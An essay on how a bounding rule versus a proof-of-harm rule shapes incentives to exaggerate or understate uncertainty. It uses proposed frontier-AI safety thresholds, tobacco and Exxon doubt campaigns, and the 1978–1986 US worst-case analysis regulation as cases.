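# Exaggerated doubt and false precision when unbounded risk is grounds for prohibition

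## How the burden of proof decides who gains from uncertainty

A bounding rule forbids an activity unless someone shows that its risk is below a set limit. Most risk regulation in the United States instead allows an activity until a government agency shows that it is too dangerous. Doubt protects the activity under that arrangement, which is why tobacco and fossil fuel companies have worked hard to create doubt. Under a bounding rule, doubt stops the activity, so opponents gain by exaggerating the uncertainty and developers gain by understating it.

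Several researchers want a bounding rule for the most capable artificial intelligence. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, called for prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless developers offer affirmative evidence of safety. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues proposed that a regulator list the harms it wants to prevent and set a risk limit for each, and that developers show their practices keep the risk below that limit. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control over AI systems and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would set a much stricter limit. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the extinction risk that humanity would accept at closer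 to 1 in 100 million per year. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, have written a version of the rule into their own safety policies.

### Why a bound and not a frequency

Nobody needs to argue about bounds for common hazards such as house fires and car crashes, because they happen often enough for analysts to calculate their rates. A catastrophe that has never happened gives analysts nothing to count, and a clean record helps less than one might expect. If an event has not occurred in *n* years of comparable operation, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability at about 3/*n*. To show a yearly risk below 1 in 1,000 from the record alone, a developer would need about 3,000 years without an accident. Showing a risk below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years, while AI developers replace their models within months.

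Nuclear engineers dealt with a similar shortage of accident records by using fault trees, which trace a damaged reactor core back to failures of components and operators. They combine the probabilities of these smaller failures to estimate the probability of core damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method does not carry over easily to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Analysts must be able to list in advance the ways a system may fail, and no such list exists for a system that can attempt almost any task in almost any setting. The substitutes for an accident record are also weak. Incident databases suffer from selective reporting and often omit what the AI system contributed. Benchmark scores show that a model has a capability, but give little idea of how often anyone will use it to cause harm. Experts can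 supply probabilities, but they struggle when they have no earlier cases to calibrate on.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also traces uncertainty to the technology itself. Developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it, so they have no blueprint for predicting its behaviour. Outside researchers know even less because they usually lack access to the model's weights, the numbers that fitting produces.

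Any single figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe is therefore largely a judgment, and a rule that tests only that figure ignores how wrong it may be. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) consider a model's "uplift", the extra help it gives someone planning an attack. A developer may compare the limit with either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval around that estimate. If the interval overlaps the limit, they want a larger study to narrow the interval. They would also let regulators refuse some uses, such as those in healthcare or lending, because the risk estimates are too uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level.

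Such a rule is most restrictive where nobody agrees on how to calculate a bound, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that companies should have to prove that their systems are safe, but conceded that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly simple to define for an aircraft. Until regulators accept a method for calculating a bound, a bounding rule for AI amounts to a ban.

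### The two rules

Both rules need a tolerance limit, the level of risk above which a society will not accept an activity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British figures for nuclear plants, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set their limits by what a model can do, which leaves the tolerable level of risk implicit. Even a numerical limit is easy to misread. *Taking control* gives the US limit for reactors as a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks nearby. Wasil and colleagues point out that the figure in the regulator's safety goals means 0.1% of other risks that people already run.

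Under a *proof-of-harm rule*, an activity may continue until someone shows that its risk exceeds the tolerance limit. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) explains that the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was a rule of this type. The phrase "unreasonable risk" appeared more than 35 times in the act, and each time the burden of proof fell on the Environmental Protection Agency. A *bounding rule* bars the activity unless someone shows that the upper bound on its risk is below the limit. An upper bound is a value that, on a credible argument, the true risk does not exceed, and it can be far above the best estimate. A risk that nobody can quantify has no upper bound, so the rule bars the activity.

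A bounding rule is related to the precautionary principle, a name that covers several different ideas. The weak version, which 172 countries adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. It lets regulators act early but does not shift the burden of proof. Under the *strong precautionary principle*, as Sachs defines and defends it, regulation should apply by presumption when an activity poses serious threats to health or the environment, even if scientists cannot yet establish their nature or extent, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of overcoming that presumption. A bounding rule is a strict form of this, in which the activity is presumed prohibited unless the proponent meets a numerical limit. Sachs would also accept milder presumptions, such as warnings or restrictions on use. MacLeod's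 *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* collects nine formulations, including an extreme one from a 1982 United Nations text, under which an activity "shall not proceed" where people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. That text contains no tolerance limit, so evidence short of full understanding would never be enough.

The choice of rule can determine whether uncertainty leads to a ban or to less scrutiny, as two American decisions compared in Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* show. On December 21, 2004, a federal task force "could not be sure" that prescription drugs from Canada would be safe, and recommended that importing them remain illegal. The next day, the Forest Service decided that it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, and dropped the requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans.

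### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that the tolerance limit is 1 in 1,000 and the evidence on some risk supports a range rather than a single number. A proof-of-harm rule restricts the activity only if the lower end of the range is above the limit. A bounding rule permits it only if the upper end is below the limit. When the whole range falls on one side of the limit, the two rules lead to the same decision. When the range straddles the limit, the proof-of-harm rule permits the activity and the bounding rule forbids it, so anyone with a stake in the decision has an interest in where the range ends.

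Suppose a product under the proof-of-harm rule has a risk of between 2 and 20 in 1,000, with a best estimate of 6. Even the lower end exceeds the limit, so the regulator restricts the product. Its maker then pays for studies designed to find nothing and uses them to argue that the risk might be zero. The range now runs from 0 to 20, so the regulator can no longer show that the risk exceeds the limit, and the product goes back on sale. The maker never had to dispute the estimate of 6 or claim that the product was safe. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* makes the general point that most scientific findings are probabilistic, so if agencies may not regulate until the case is unambiguous, their opponents can defeat most rules or delay them, often for decades.

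Suppose an activity under the bounding rule has a risk of between 0.1 and 0.5 in 1,000, with a best estimate of 0.2. The upper end is half the limit, so the activity goes ahead. An opponent then proposes a chain of events that would raise the risk to 5 in 1,000. The evidence gives the chain no real support, but nobody can quite rule it out. If the regulator accepts the new upper end, the activity stops, even though the best estimate is still 0.2.

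A developer can exploit the same rule from the other side. Suppose the ordinary ways its system might fail again give a risk of 0.1 to 0.5 in 1,000, with a best estimate of 0.2. This time there is also good evidence for one further scenario. The developer's own analysts give it a one in ten chance of being a real danger, in which case the risk is 5 in 1,000. An honest upper bound is then 5, and the activity should not proceed. The developer leaves the scenario out, reports an upper bound of 0.5 and passes. Including the scenario would leave the most likely value at 0.2 and raise the average from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Both averages are below the limit, so a regulator who tested averages would have approved the system anyway.

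The maker and the opponent both engaged in *manufactured doubt*, which means creating or exaggerating uncertainty because a decision depends on it. *The science of spin* uses the term more narrowly, for actions that deliberately misrepresent knowable facts to promote an agenda. That definition suits a company that hides evidence of harm, but it fits less well when the facts really are unknown and a party only exaggerates how much is unknown. A bounding rule is more likely to tempt parties into this kind of exaggeration.

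The developer's report is an instance of *false precision*, a risk estimate with a narrower range than the evidence supports. The economist Charles Manski calls this fault "incredible certitude". In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that weak assumptions usually yield only bounds, and that researchers reach exact figures by adding assumptions they cannot defend. For example, if a developer runs 1,000 safety tests, loses the results of 20 and finds no failure in the other 980, the failure rate in the full set lies anywhere between 0 and 2%. If the developer assumes that the lost tests went like the rest, the estimate becomes exactly 0%, even though the data are the same.

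### Evidence of strategy

In two of the invented disputes, the developer says that the risk is at most 0.5 in 1,000 and the opponent says that it could be 5 in 1,000. The opponent is exaggerating in one dispute and the developer is concealing something in the other, but an outsider cannot tell which is which from the published numbers or from what each side stands to gain. An opponent who wants the activity stopped may sincerely believe in the extra scenario and may be right about it, and a developer who benefits from a confident estimate may honestly believe it.

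False precision, too, often arises without anyone planning it. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how a Dutch ministry asked the national public health institute to assume that a statistical association between overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia was causal, and to estimate how many cases the lines would cause. The institute answered 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year. Later reviewers found 35 assumptions behind that figure, and the most influential ones tended to have the weakest support. The causal link itself topped their list, and without it the answer is zero. The institute had done what the ministry asked, and the narrow range misleads only readers who forget that it assumes causation. Manski also blames ordinary incentives, since science rewards strong findings and the public wants simple answers.

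Calling a doubt or an estimate strategic requires evidence of how the party behaved, and the best evidence is internal documents. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* recalls the tobacco executive who wrote down the slogan "Doubt is our product", which is hard to read as sincere doubt. Such papers seldom become public, so an investigator often has to look for selective reporting instead, such as a party commissioning ten analyses and releasing the three it likes, or dropping a scenario after seeing what it does to the total. A dropped scenario is hard to spot in the final report, and drafts and earlier versions of the model reveal more. Saltelli and colleagues quote an old warning that a complex simulation has enough adjustable parameters to produce almost any result, often with plausible values throughout.

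The remaining kind of evidence is a standard of proof that shifts with the result, though it is easy to accuse people of this wrongly. Scientists can make a false positive error, calling a harmless thing harmful, or a false negative error, calling a harmful thing harmless. Under some versions of the precautionary principle, MacLeod notes, scientists should prefer false positives. Someone who holds that view is being consistent when they always want more evidence for safety than for harm. A party deserves suspicion when it rejects a method after an unwelcome number, having relied on the same method when the number was welcome. Freudenburg's two decisions are not an example of this, because they came from different bodies with different duties.

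The following sections apply this test to each side. The word "strategy" fits where documents, selective reporting or shifting standards point to it. Without such evidence, we can say only that a party's opinion coincides with its interest.

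## Tobacco and fossil fuel companies under a proof-of-harm rule

American cigarette companies left an unusually full record of manufactured doubt, because lawsuits in the 1990s made their internal files public. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway studied those files for *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner 2018) retells their account and then models it mathematically. The companies' trouble began in December 1952, when *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article on cigarettes and cancer. Within a year, doctors in New York had shown that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours.

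On December 14, 1953, the heads of almost all the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to public relations, as Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts. They hired John Hill, whose firm Hill and Knowlton was already defending chemical manufacturers over food additives. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that paying for science would help them more than avoiding it.

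In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching about 43 million people. PBS Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text. The companies said they believed their products were harmless but offered no evidence for this. They wrote that there was "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that the statistics could equally well implicate many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

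Some of the signatories may have meant it, since a lawyer who represented the industry later said that many officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to prove false. But the companies' own scientists gave them less and less reason to expect that. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist consulted leading researchers in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one believed smoking causes lung cancer. PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* cites a 1963 memo by Brown and Williamson's general counsel as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers by then. In public, the industry maintained until 1999 that nobody had proved smoking harmful.

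The slogan "Doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 Brown and Williamson proposal for cigarette advertisements that would also carry text defending smoking. Its writers called doubt the best means of competing with the facts in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, which tentatively attributes the document to the company's marketing staff, they hoped to put across "the real facts about smoking and health" once they had established a controversy, and an accompanying paper called the link with cancer a "false conviction". They may therefore have believed what they wanted the public to believe. The proposal proves that they were selling doubt, but the scientists' papers are needed to show that the industry had reason to know better. A 1972 memo is harder to excuse, because in it a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association,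 described a nearly twenty-year-old strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

### How the companies produced doubt

Much of the research the companies funded did not address the question they had promised to answer. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's scientific director testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey, only one in six scientists funded by its successor said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Industry lawyers helped choose the projects, a practice that *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) investigates using leaked company papers. The science could still be excellent. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a respected researcher whose work on asbestos and lung cancer the industry supported. Hueper was right that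 asbestos causes lung cancer, and each additional cause made it easier for the industry to draw attention away from cigarettes.

Companies also withheld unwelcome results. Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, wrote in 1962 that much of his department's data on cigarette smoke remained unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing or patentable compounds. In the same report he called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". To outsiders who read only what the industry published, the evidence would have looked more evenly balanced.

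A third technique was to promote independent studies that happened to favour the industry. In 1954 the research committee sent a pamphlet of this kind to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. In the 1960s the Tobacco Institute did the same through a journal for physicians and scientists. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) quotes the journal's criteria, under which the most important stories were those casting doubt on smoking as a cause of disease, and advice that the headlines should stress controversy, contradiction and unknowns.

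The companies also demanded certainty. On Hill and Knowlton's advice, they repeated that nobody had established cause and effect, that statistics could not provide the answer, and that much more research was needed. Researchers can call for more research on almost any subject, so the companies could keep using this claim to justify delay.

The aspirin industry made the same demand. By 1980 four studies had found that children who took aspirin for chickenpox or flu were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, which killed one in three of its victims. US doctors reported 555 cases that year. Aspirin manufacturers listed 17 flaws in the studies and asked for better ones. With help from the White House budget office, they delayed a major public education programme by two years and warning labels by four. The labels became mandatory in 1986, after a lawsuit, and the syndrome has since almost disappeared.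 Some of the 17 flaws may have been real, since studies of this kind always have some. But the companies kept selling aspirin without warnings during the delay, which left children at risk.

A dispute over dichlorobenzidine, a chemical used in dyes, shows how a clean record can serve the same purpose. In 1973 its manufacturers told the US workplace safety agency that they knew of "not a single case" of cancer from it, although several studies had found that it caused cancer in animals. Workers at one plant had switched to it from benzidine, a known carcinogen, only in the mid-1960s. They had not been exposed long enough to show an effect, and the company could blame any cancers on benzidine. A 1995 study found eight times the expected rate of bladder cancer among workers who had started there after the switch. Under a bounding rule, the manufacturers' case would have been incomplete because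 the record was so short.

### The campaigns against climate policy

By the early 1990s coal and electricity companies also faced a scientific consensus, in their case about global warming. In 1991 their trade associations created the Information Council for the Environment and spent $510,000 on trial advertising campaigns between February and August. They chose the name after focus groups showed that Americans trusted scientists more than politicians or activists. The campaign's aim, which the researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". In one advertisement, the council asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the earth was getting warmer. An officer of the American Meteorological Society pointed out that Minneapolis had warmed by at least a degree over the century. The campaign collapsed after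 environmental activists leaked its internal memos to the press.

A broader group drew up a second plan in 1998, a few months after governments signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions. Its drafters included representatives of Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company and several conservative and libertarian organisations, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*. They proposed spending several million dollars over several years to reach audiences that included journalists, policymakers and teachers. The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* set a goal of getting most Americans to recognise "significant uncertainties" in climate science and so raise questions with policymakers, including Congress. The drafters would declare victory when average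 citizens "understood" these uncertainties.

Climate science contained significant uncertainties in 1998, and a company could honestly say so. The plan is evidence of strategy because its drafters decided in advance what the public should conclude and intended to measure progress with polls before and during the campaign. It is weaker evidence of what they privately believed about the climate, for which Exxon's own research is the best source.

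Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed. Ten matched observed temperatures within the margin of error. Some of the others had assumed the wrong amount of future greenhouse gas, and correcting for this raised the number of matches to 12. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each scenario within it, gives a success rate as high as 83%. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for academic and government models from the same era.

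The researchers also calculated a "skill score", which compares a projection's errors with the errors from assuming that temperatures will not change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those that Exxon's own scientists modelled, usually with academic co-authors, averaged 72%. The forecasts that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

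The projections came true, but Exxon's managers could not have known in 1982 that they would. The more damaging comparison is between the uncertainty that the company's scientists reported at the time and the uncertainty that the company described in public. The scientists' average projection had a margin of about 21% either way, close to the 16% of independent researchers, and they never suggested that human activity might cause no warming at all. Their median estimate of when the human effect would become detectable was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected the effect.

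The company's public range was much wider. Like the maker in the invented example, the company stretched the range until it included zero. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in a report that year the company said that science could not confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models were too poor to distinguish the effects of carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million from those at 450. Exxon's scientists had put the difference at 1.3°C in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among managers.

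The study has some limits. Company scientists reproduced four of the 16 projections from other people's work, and a projection with wide error bars passes the matching test more easily than one without any. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to some plaintiffs suing oil companies. None of this affects the contrast between the internal reports and the public statements, which anyone can check in the documents.

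### How real results can mislead

The documents establish what the companies intended, but it is harder to tell how much the companies delayed regulation. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies made large political contributions, so regulation might have come slowly even without propaganda. Weatherall and colleagues built their model to study the effect of propaganda on its own.

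Scientists in the model choose between two options. Option A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Option B is new and slightly better, with a success rate of, say, 55%, but the scientists know only that the rate is either 55% or 45%. Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think B is to be better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with the colleagues they are linked to. Those who favour A use A, which produces no evidence about B. All the scientists then update their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The run ends when all the scientists are almost certain that B is better or have all settled on A.

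Policymakers do no experiments. They start out sceptical, with credences below 0.5, and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results but passes on only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded. Nobody falsifies results, and the propagandist doesn't influence the scientists.

A short calculation shows why this can work. A success is 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely if B is the better option. Each success multiplies a policymaker's odds that B is better by 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. A study of ten trials has an average of 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one.

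Suppose 20 scientists each run such a study. By chance, about five of the studies will have more failures than successes, with a combined surplus of about 16 failures. The propagandist passes on all five. A policymaker who also listens directly to ten of the scientists hears, on average, a combined surplus of ten successes from them. The failures outweigh the successes, so the policymaker's confidence in B falls. Over many rounds, the scientists become sure of the truth while the policymaker becomes sure of the opposite. To move towards the truth on average, the policymaker would have to listen to about 16 of the 20 scientists.

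If each scientist runs 100 trials instead of ten, an average study has ten more successes than failures. Only about three of the 20 studies have more failures than successes. Together, those three still have about 16 more failures than successes, so listening to two scientists is enough to outweigh the propagandist. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than one study in 1,000 has more failures than successes, and the propagandist has almost nothing to pass on.

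Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 4 to 50 scientists. In many settings, a propagandist made policymakers who would otherwise have held accurate beliefs nearly certain of the wrong answer, even though the scientists had reached the right one. Policymakers were easiest to mislead when studies were small, when B was only slightly better than A and when they listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often made matters worse, because policymakers still listened to the same number while the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate also helped a propagandist who was already moving policymakers toward the wrong answer.

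The researchers then let the propagandist run its own studies. With enough money for 1,000 trials, a single large study would almost certainly favour B. If the propagandist instead runs 1,000 studies of one trial each and publishes only the 450 or so failures, B appears never to work. Passing on other people's results was still often more effective, especially in a large field with small studies. It also costs less, and critics cannot dismiss the results as industry research.

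Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. When a journalist in the model reported one study for each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw all the evidence. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had a legal duty to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this duty to get its own science on air.

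The policymakers in the model are easier to fool than a competent agency would be. They never suspect that anyone has selected the evidence, and they count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, particularly over policymakers who listened to many scientists. A real agency can also commission a review that pools every published study, which shows that the stray results are outliers. The model is therefore better evidence that selective sharing can mislead the public and busy legislators than that it can mislead an expert regulator.

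### Why delay was enough

An expert regulator who recognizes the selection may still be unable to act if the law or the courts require an unambiguous case. In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, Freudenburg and fellow sociologists Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson argue that people who call for proof before regulation sometimes do so as a deliberate tactic, not just because they misunderstand science. More research does not defeat the tactic unless the rule states how much evidence is enough. Michaels and Monforton, whose article is mostly about industry, accept that environmental activists can use the same tactic by demanding certainty that a new technology or policy will do no harm.

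Industry had the advantage in these disputes because its products were already on sale and stayed on sale while the argument continued. Ten years of slow progress gave a cigarette company ten more years of revenue. The companies could therefore benefit from delay without convincing anyone that cigarettes were safe or that the planet was not warming. In the model, even a propagandist who is losing slows the policymakers down.

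The tobacco companies also knew more about their products than regulators did. Rodgman's department had analysed cigarette smoke in detail, and the rule gave his employer no reason to release results that could help a regulator prove harm. Exxon had less of an advantage because its scientists knew about as much as academics did and published some of their projections in journals. The company therefore relied more on the public's unfamiliarity with the published science than on secret data.

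The companies also had little to fear from being found out. In 2006, seven years after the Justice Department brought its case, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette makers had engaged in racketeering. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that her 1,653-page ruling imposed only minor sanctions because, she explained, an appeals court had limited what she could impose. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, and announced an appeal.

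## The US requirement to analyse the worst case, 1978 to 1986

For several years, American environmental law required whoever wanted to act to do extra work when information was missing, whereas the rules that protected cigarettes and fossil fuels treated missing information as a reason to wait. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. This also applies to private projects that need a federal permit. The act doesn't specify what an agency should do when it cannot predict the effects, and some agencies treated their ignorance as a reason to leave a subject out of the statement.

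In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House body that oversees the act, issued a binding regulation for such cases, 40 CFR 1502.22 (reprinted when it was replaced, in Council on Environmental Quality, 1986). An agency that lacked information about significant harm first had to say so. If the information was essential to choosing among alternatives and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the action against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it then decided to proceed, it had to analyse the worst case and indicate its probability. The Council's 1981 guidance gave the example of a cooling plant that would suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency would have to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery,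 along with less severe, more likely outcomes.

The regulation required agencies to analyse the worst case but set no limit on the risk they could accept. An agency could describe a catastrophe, explain that it was remote and go ahead, so the regulation was not a bounding rule. But a court could halt a project until the agency had written an adequate analysis, and the halt could last for years if the agency could not or would not write one. The requirement also applied only where important information was missing, which gave agencies a reason to say that they already knew enough.

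### Oil tankers in Galveston Bay

An appeals court first interpreted the regulation in a dispute over a proposed oil port at Galveston, Texas. About 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spend part of their lives in Galveston Bay. Oil tankers averaging 50,000 deadweight tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay. The developers wanted to deepen the channels for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. According to the Southern District of Texas' *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1982), this would raise the largest spill a single tanker could cause in the sensitive parts of the bay from about 28 million gallons to 49 million.

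The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the work, argued that bigger ships would mean fewer trips and no greater probability of a major spill. It modelled how oil from an average spill would spread over 24 hours. Everyone in the case agreed that existing methods could not predict where the oil from a total cargo loss would go after the first day. The Corps nevertheless concluded that "any substantial spill" might do severe local damage but would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. This was false precision, and even the trial judge, who upheld the permits, said that the model did not support the conclusion.

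The Sierra Club and four other plaintiffs asked for an analysis of a supertanker losing its entire cargo in the bay. The trial judge refused, calling it guesswork. In January 1983 the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states reversed that decision. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, Judge Gee (1983) reasoned that a court could not demand an accurate method, because the regulation applied precisely where accurate methods did not exist. The analysis needed only a base of real information from which to project. The Sierra Club had shown that there was such a base, since scientists knew the bay's tides and currents. The Corps was to weigh how remote the disaster was after analysing it.

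Gee also limited what challengers could demand. He wrote in a footnote, later quoted in the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984), that the Corps could ignore "phantasmagoria hypothesized without a firm basis in evidence". It could also ignore disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely.

The court sent the permits back to the Corps and stressed that it was not forbidding the port. Further delay probably killed the project, as the developers had warned it could. In a master's thesis, *Analysis of a Worst Case Oil Spill Requirement for a Galveston, Texas*, Meisner (1986) judged that the port was probably no longer economically viable because oil imports and prices had changed during the dispute. Meisner also concluded that including the worst case from the start would have been better for the Corps, both economically and environmentally. The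 regulation was not the only cause of the delay, because the court also faulted the Corps for leaving out the environmental costs of other cargo that the deeper channel would bring.

### Herbicides in Oregon's forests

At Galveston everyone accepted that a huge spill could happen and would do great damage. The herbicide cases were harder because nobody knew whether there was any harm. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the western United States, sprayed forests near Medford, Oregon, to clear plants that competed with timber. In its 1978 impact statement, the Bureau covered 14 herbicides but discussed the human health effects of only one, Silvex, whose use the Environmental Protection Agency later suspended. For the others, the Bureau noted that no adverse effects were known.

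A group of people who lived near or used the forests sued in 1979. The dispute centred on 2,4-D, a common weedkiller. One of the Bureau's experts conceded that scientists were unsure whether it caused cancer. The trial judge found uncertainty about what dose was safe, "or if there is one", and the Bureau did not contest that finding. It argued instead that it need not analyse a harm it considered improbable, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had already registered the herbicides for use.

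The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both arguments in December 1983. In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark*, Judge Wright (1983) acknowledged that the case differed from Galveston because the missing information concerned the probability of any harm. He held that a worst-case analysis was required if the safe dose might be very low or might not exist. The ruling made the regulation much easier to trigger, because scientists can rarely exclude every possibility of harm from a chemical.

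The Bureau did write a worst-case analysis for its district around Eugene, but a second Ninth Circuit ruling found it inadequate. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), this was because the Bureau had stated that exposure was harmless at low enough doses, although available studies contradicted this. The court told it to evaluate the range of worst possible effects, their likelihood and the consequences of going ahead without better information.

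The same ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), covered spraying by the Forest Service in Oregon's Five Rivers Valley. Soon after spraying began there in 1979, residents reported miscarriages, birth defects in people and animals, and other illnesses. According to the ruling, county health officials asked the Forest Service to delay spraying while the Environmental Protection Agency investigated. The Forest Service refused, did no research of its own and concluded in 1981 that continued spraying would have no significant effect. Such reports do not establish that a herbicide caused the illnesses, but they gave the Forest Service good reason to investigate. The court ordered it to do original research and extended the injunctions from small areas to all the spraying at issue.

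In March 1984, in another case, District Judge James Burns went further. He barred the Forest Service from spraying herbicides anywhere in its Pacific Northwest region, and the Bureau from spraying them anywhere in Oregon, until they completed a worst-case analysis. The Forest Service published a new impact statement in December 1988 and settled with the challengers, and the court lifted the injunction against the Forest Service in May 1989.

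The Bureau's part lasted much longer. In November 1987 the court let it use four herbicides against officially listed weeds, and the Bureau then kept to those four for 23 years. Newer products that worked in smaller doses and posed less risk came on the market, but the Bureau could not use them in Oregon. The Bureau of Land Management's *Notice of Availability of the Record of Decision for Vegetation Treatments* (2010) estimated that a wider choice of herbicides would halve the spread of weeds and leave 2.2 million fewer acres infested after 15 years. That is the agency's own forecast for a policy it favoured. The whole wait is also hard to attribute to the court, since the Bureau did not formally begin the necessary statewide study until 2008.

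Agencies could satisfy the requirement, though not always at the first attempt. In 1985 a federal court in Oregon rejected a worst-case analysis of spraying against gypsy moths because it was too technical to be clear (Environmental Law Reporter, *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman*, 1985). In 1988 the Ninth Circuit accepted the Bureau's analysis for a weed programme in five northwestern states (Environmental Law Reporter, *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng*, 1988).

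### Why the government replaced the regulation

By then the Council had already repealed the requirement. In 1983 it had proposed guidance under which an agency would analyse a worst case only if its probability exceeded some threshold. Critics objected that this would weaken the study of unlikely catastrophes, which the regulation was meant to address, and the Council withdrew the proposal. In August 1985 it proposed a new regulation instead.

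The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) objected that the inquiry had no natural end, because anyone could make a worst case worse "by adding an additional variable to a hypothetical scenario". Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, had told the Council that the requirement had no link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty, and that nobody knew how to carry it out. The Council also complained that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful. Its main example was the Eugene herbicide case, in which the court had made the Bureau assume that the chemicals caused cancer, although the Bureau insisted that no credible data supported this. In April 1986, the Council wrote in its final notice that the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

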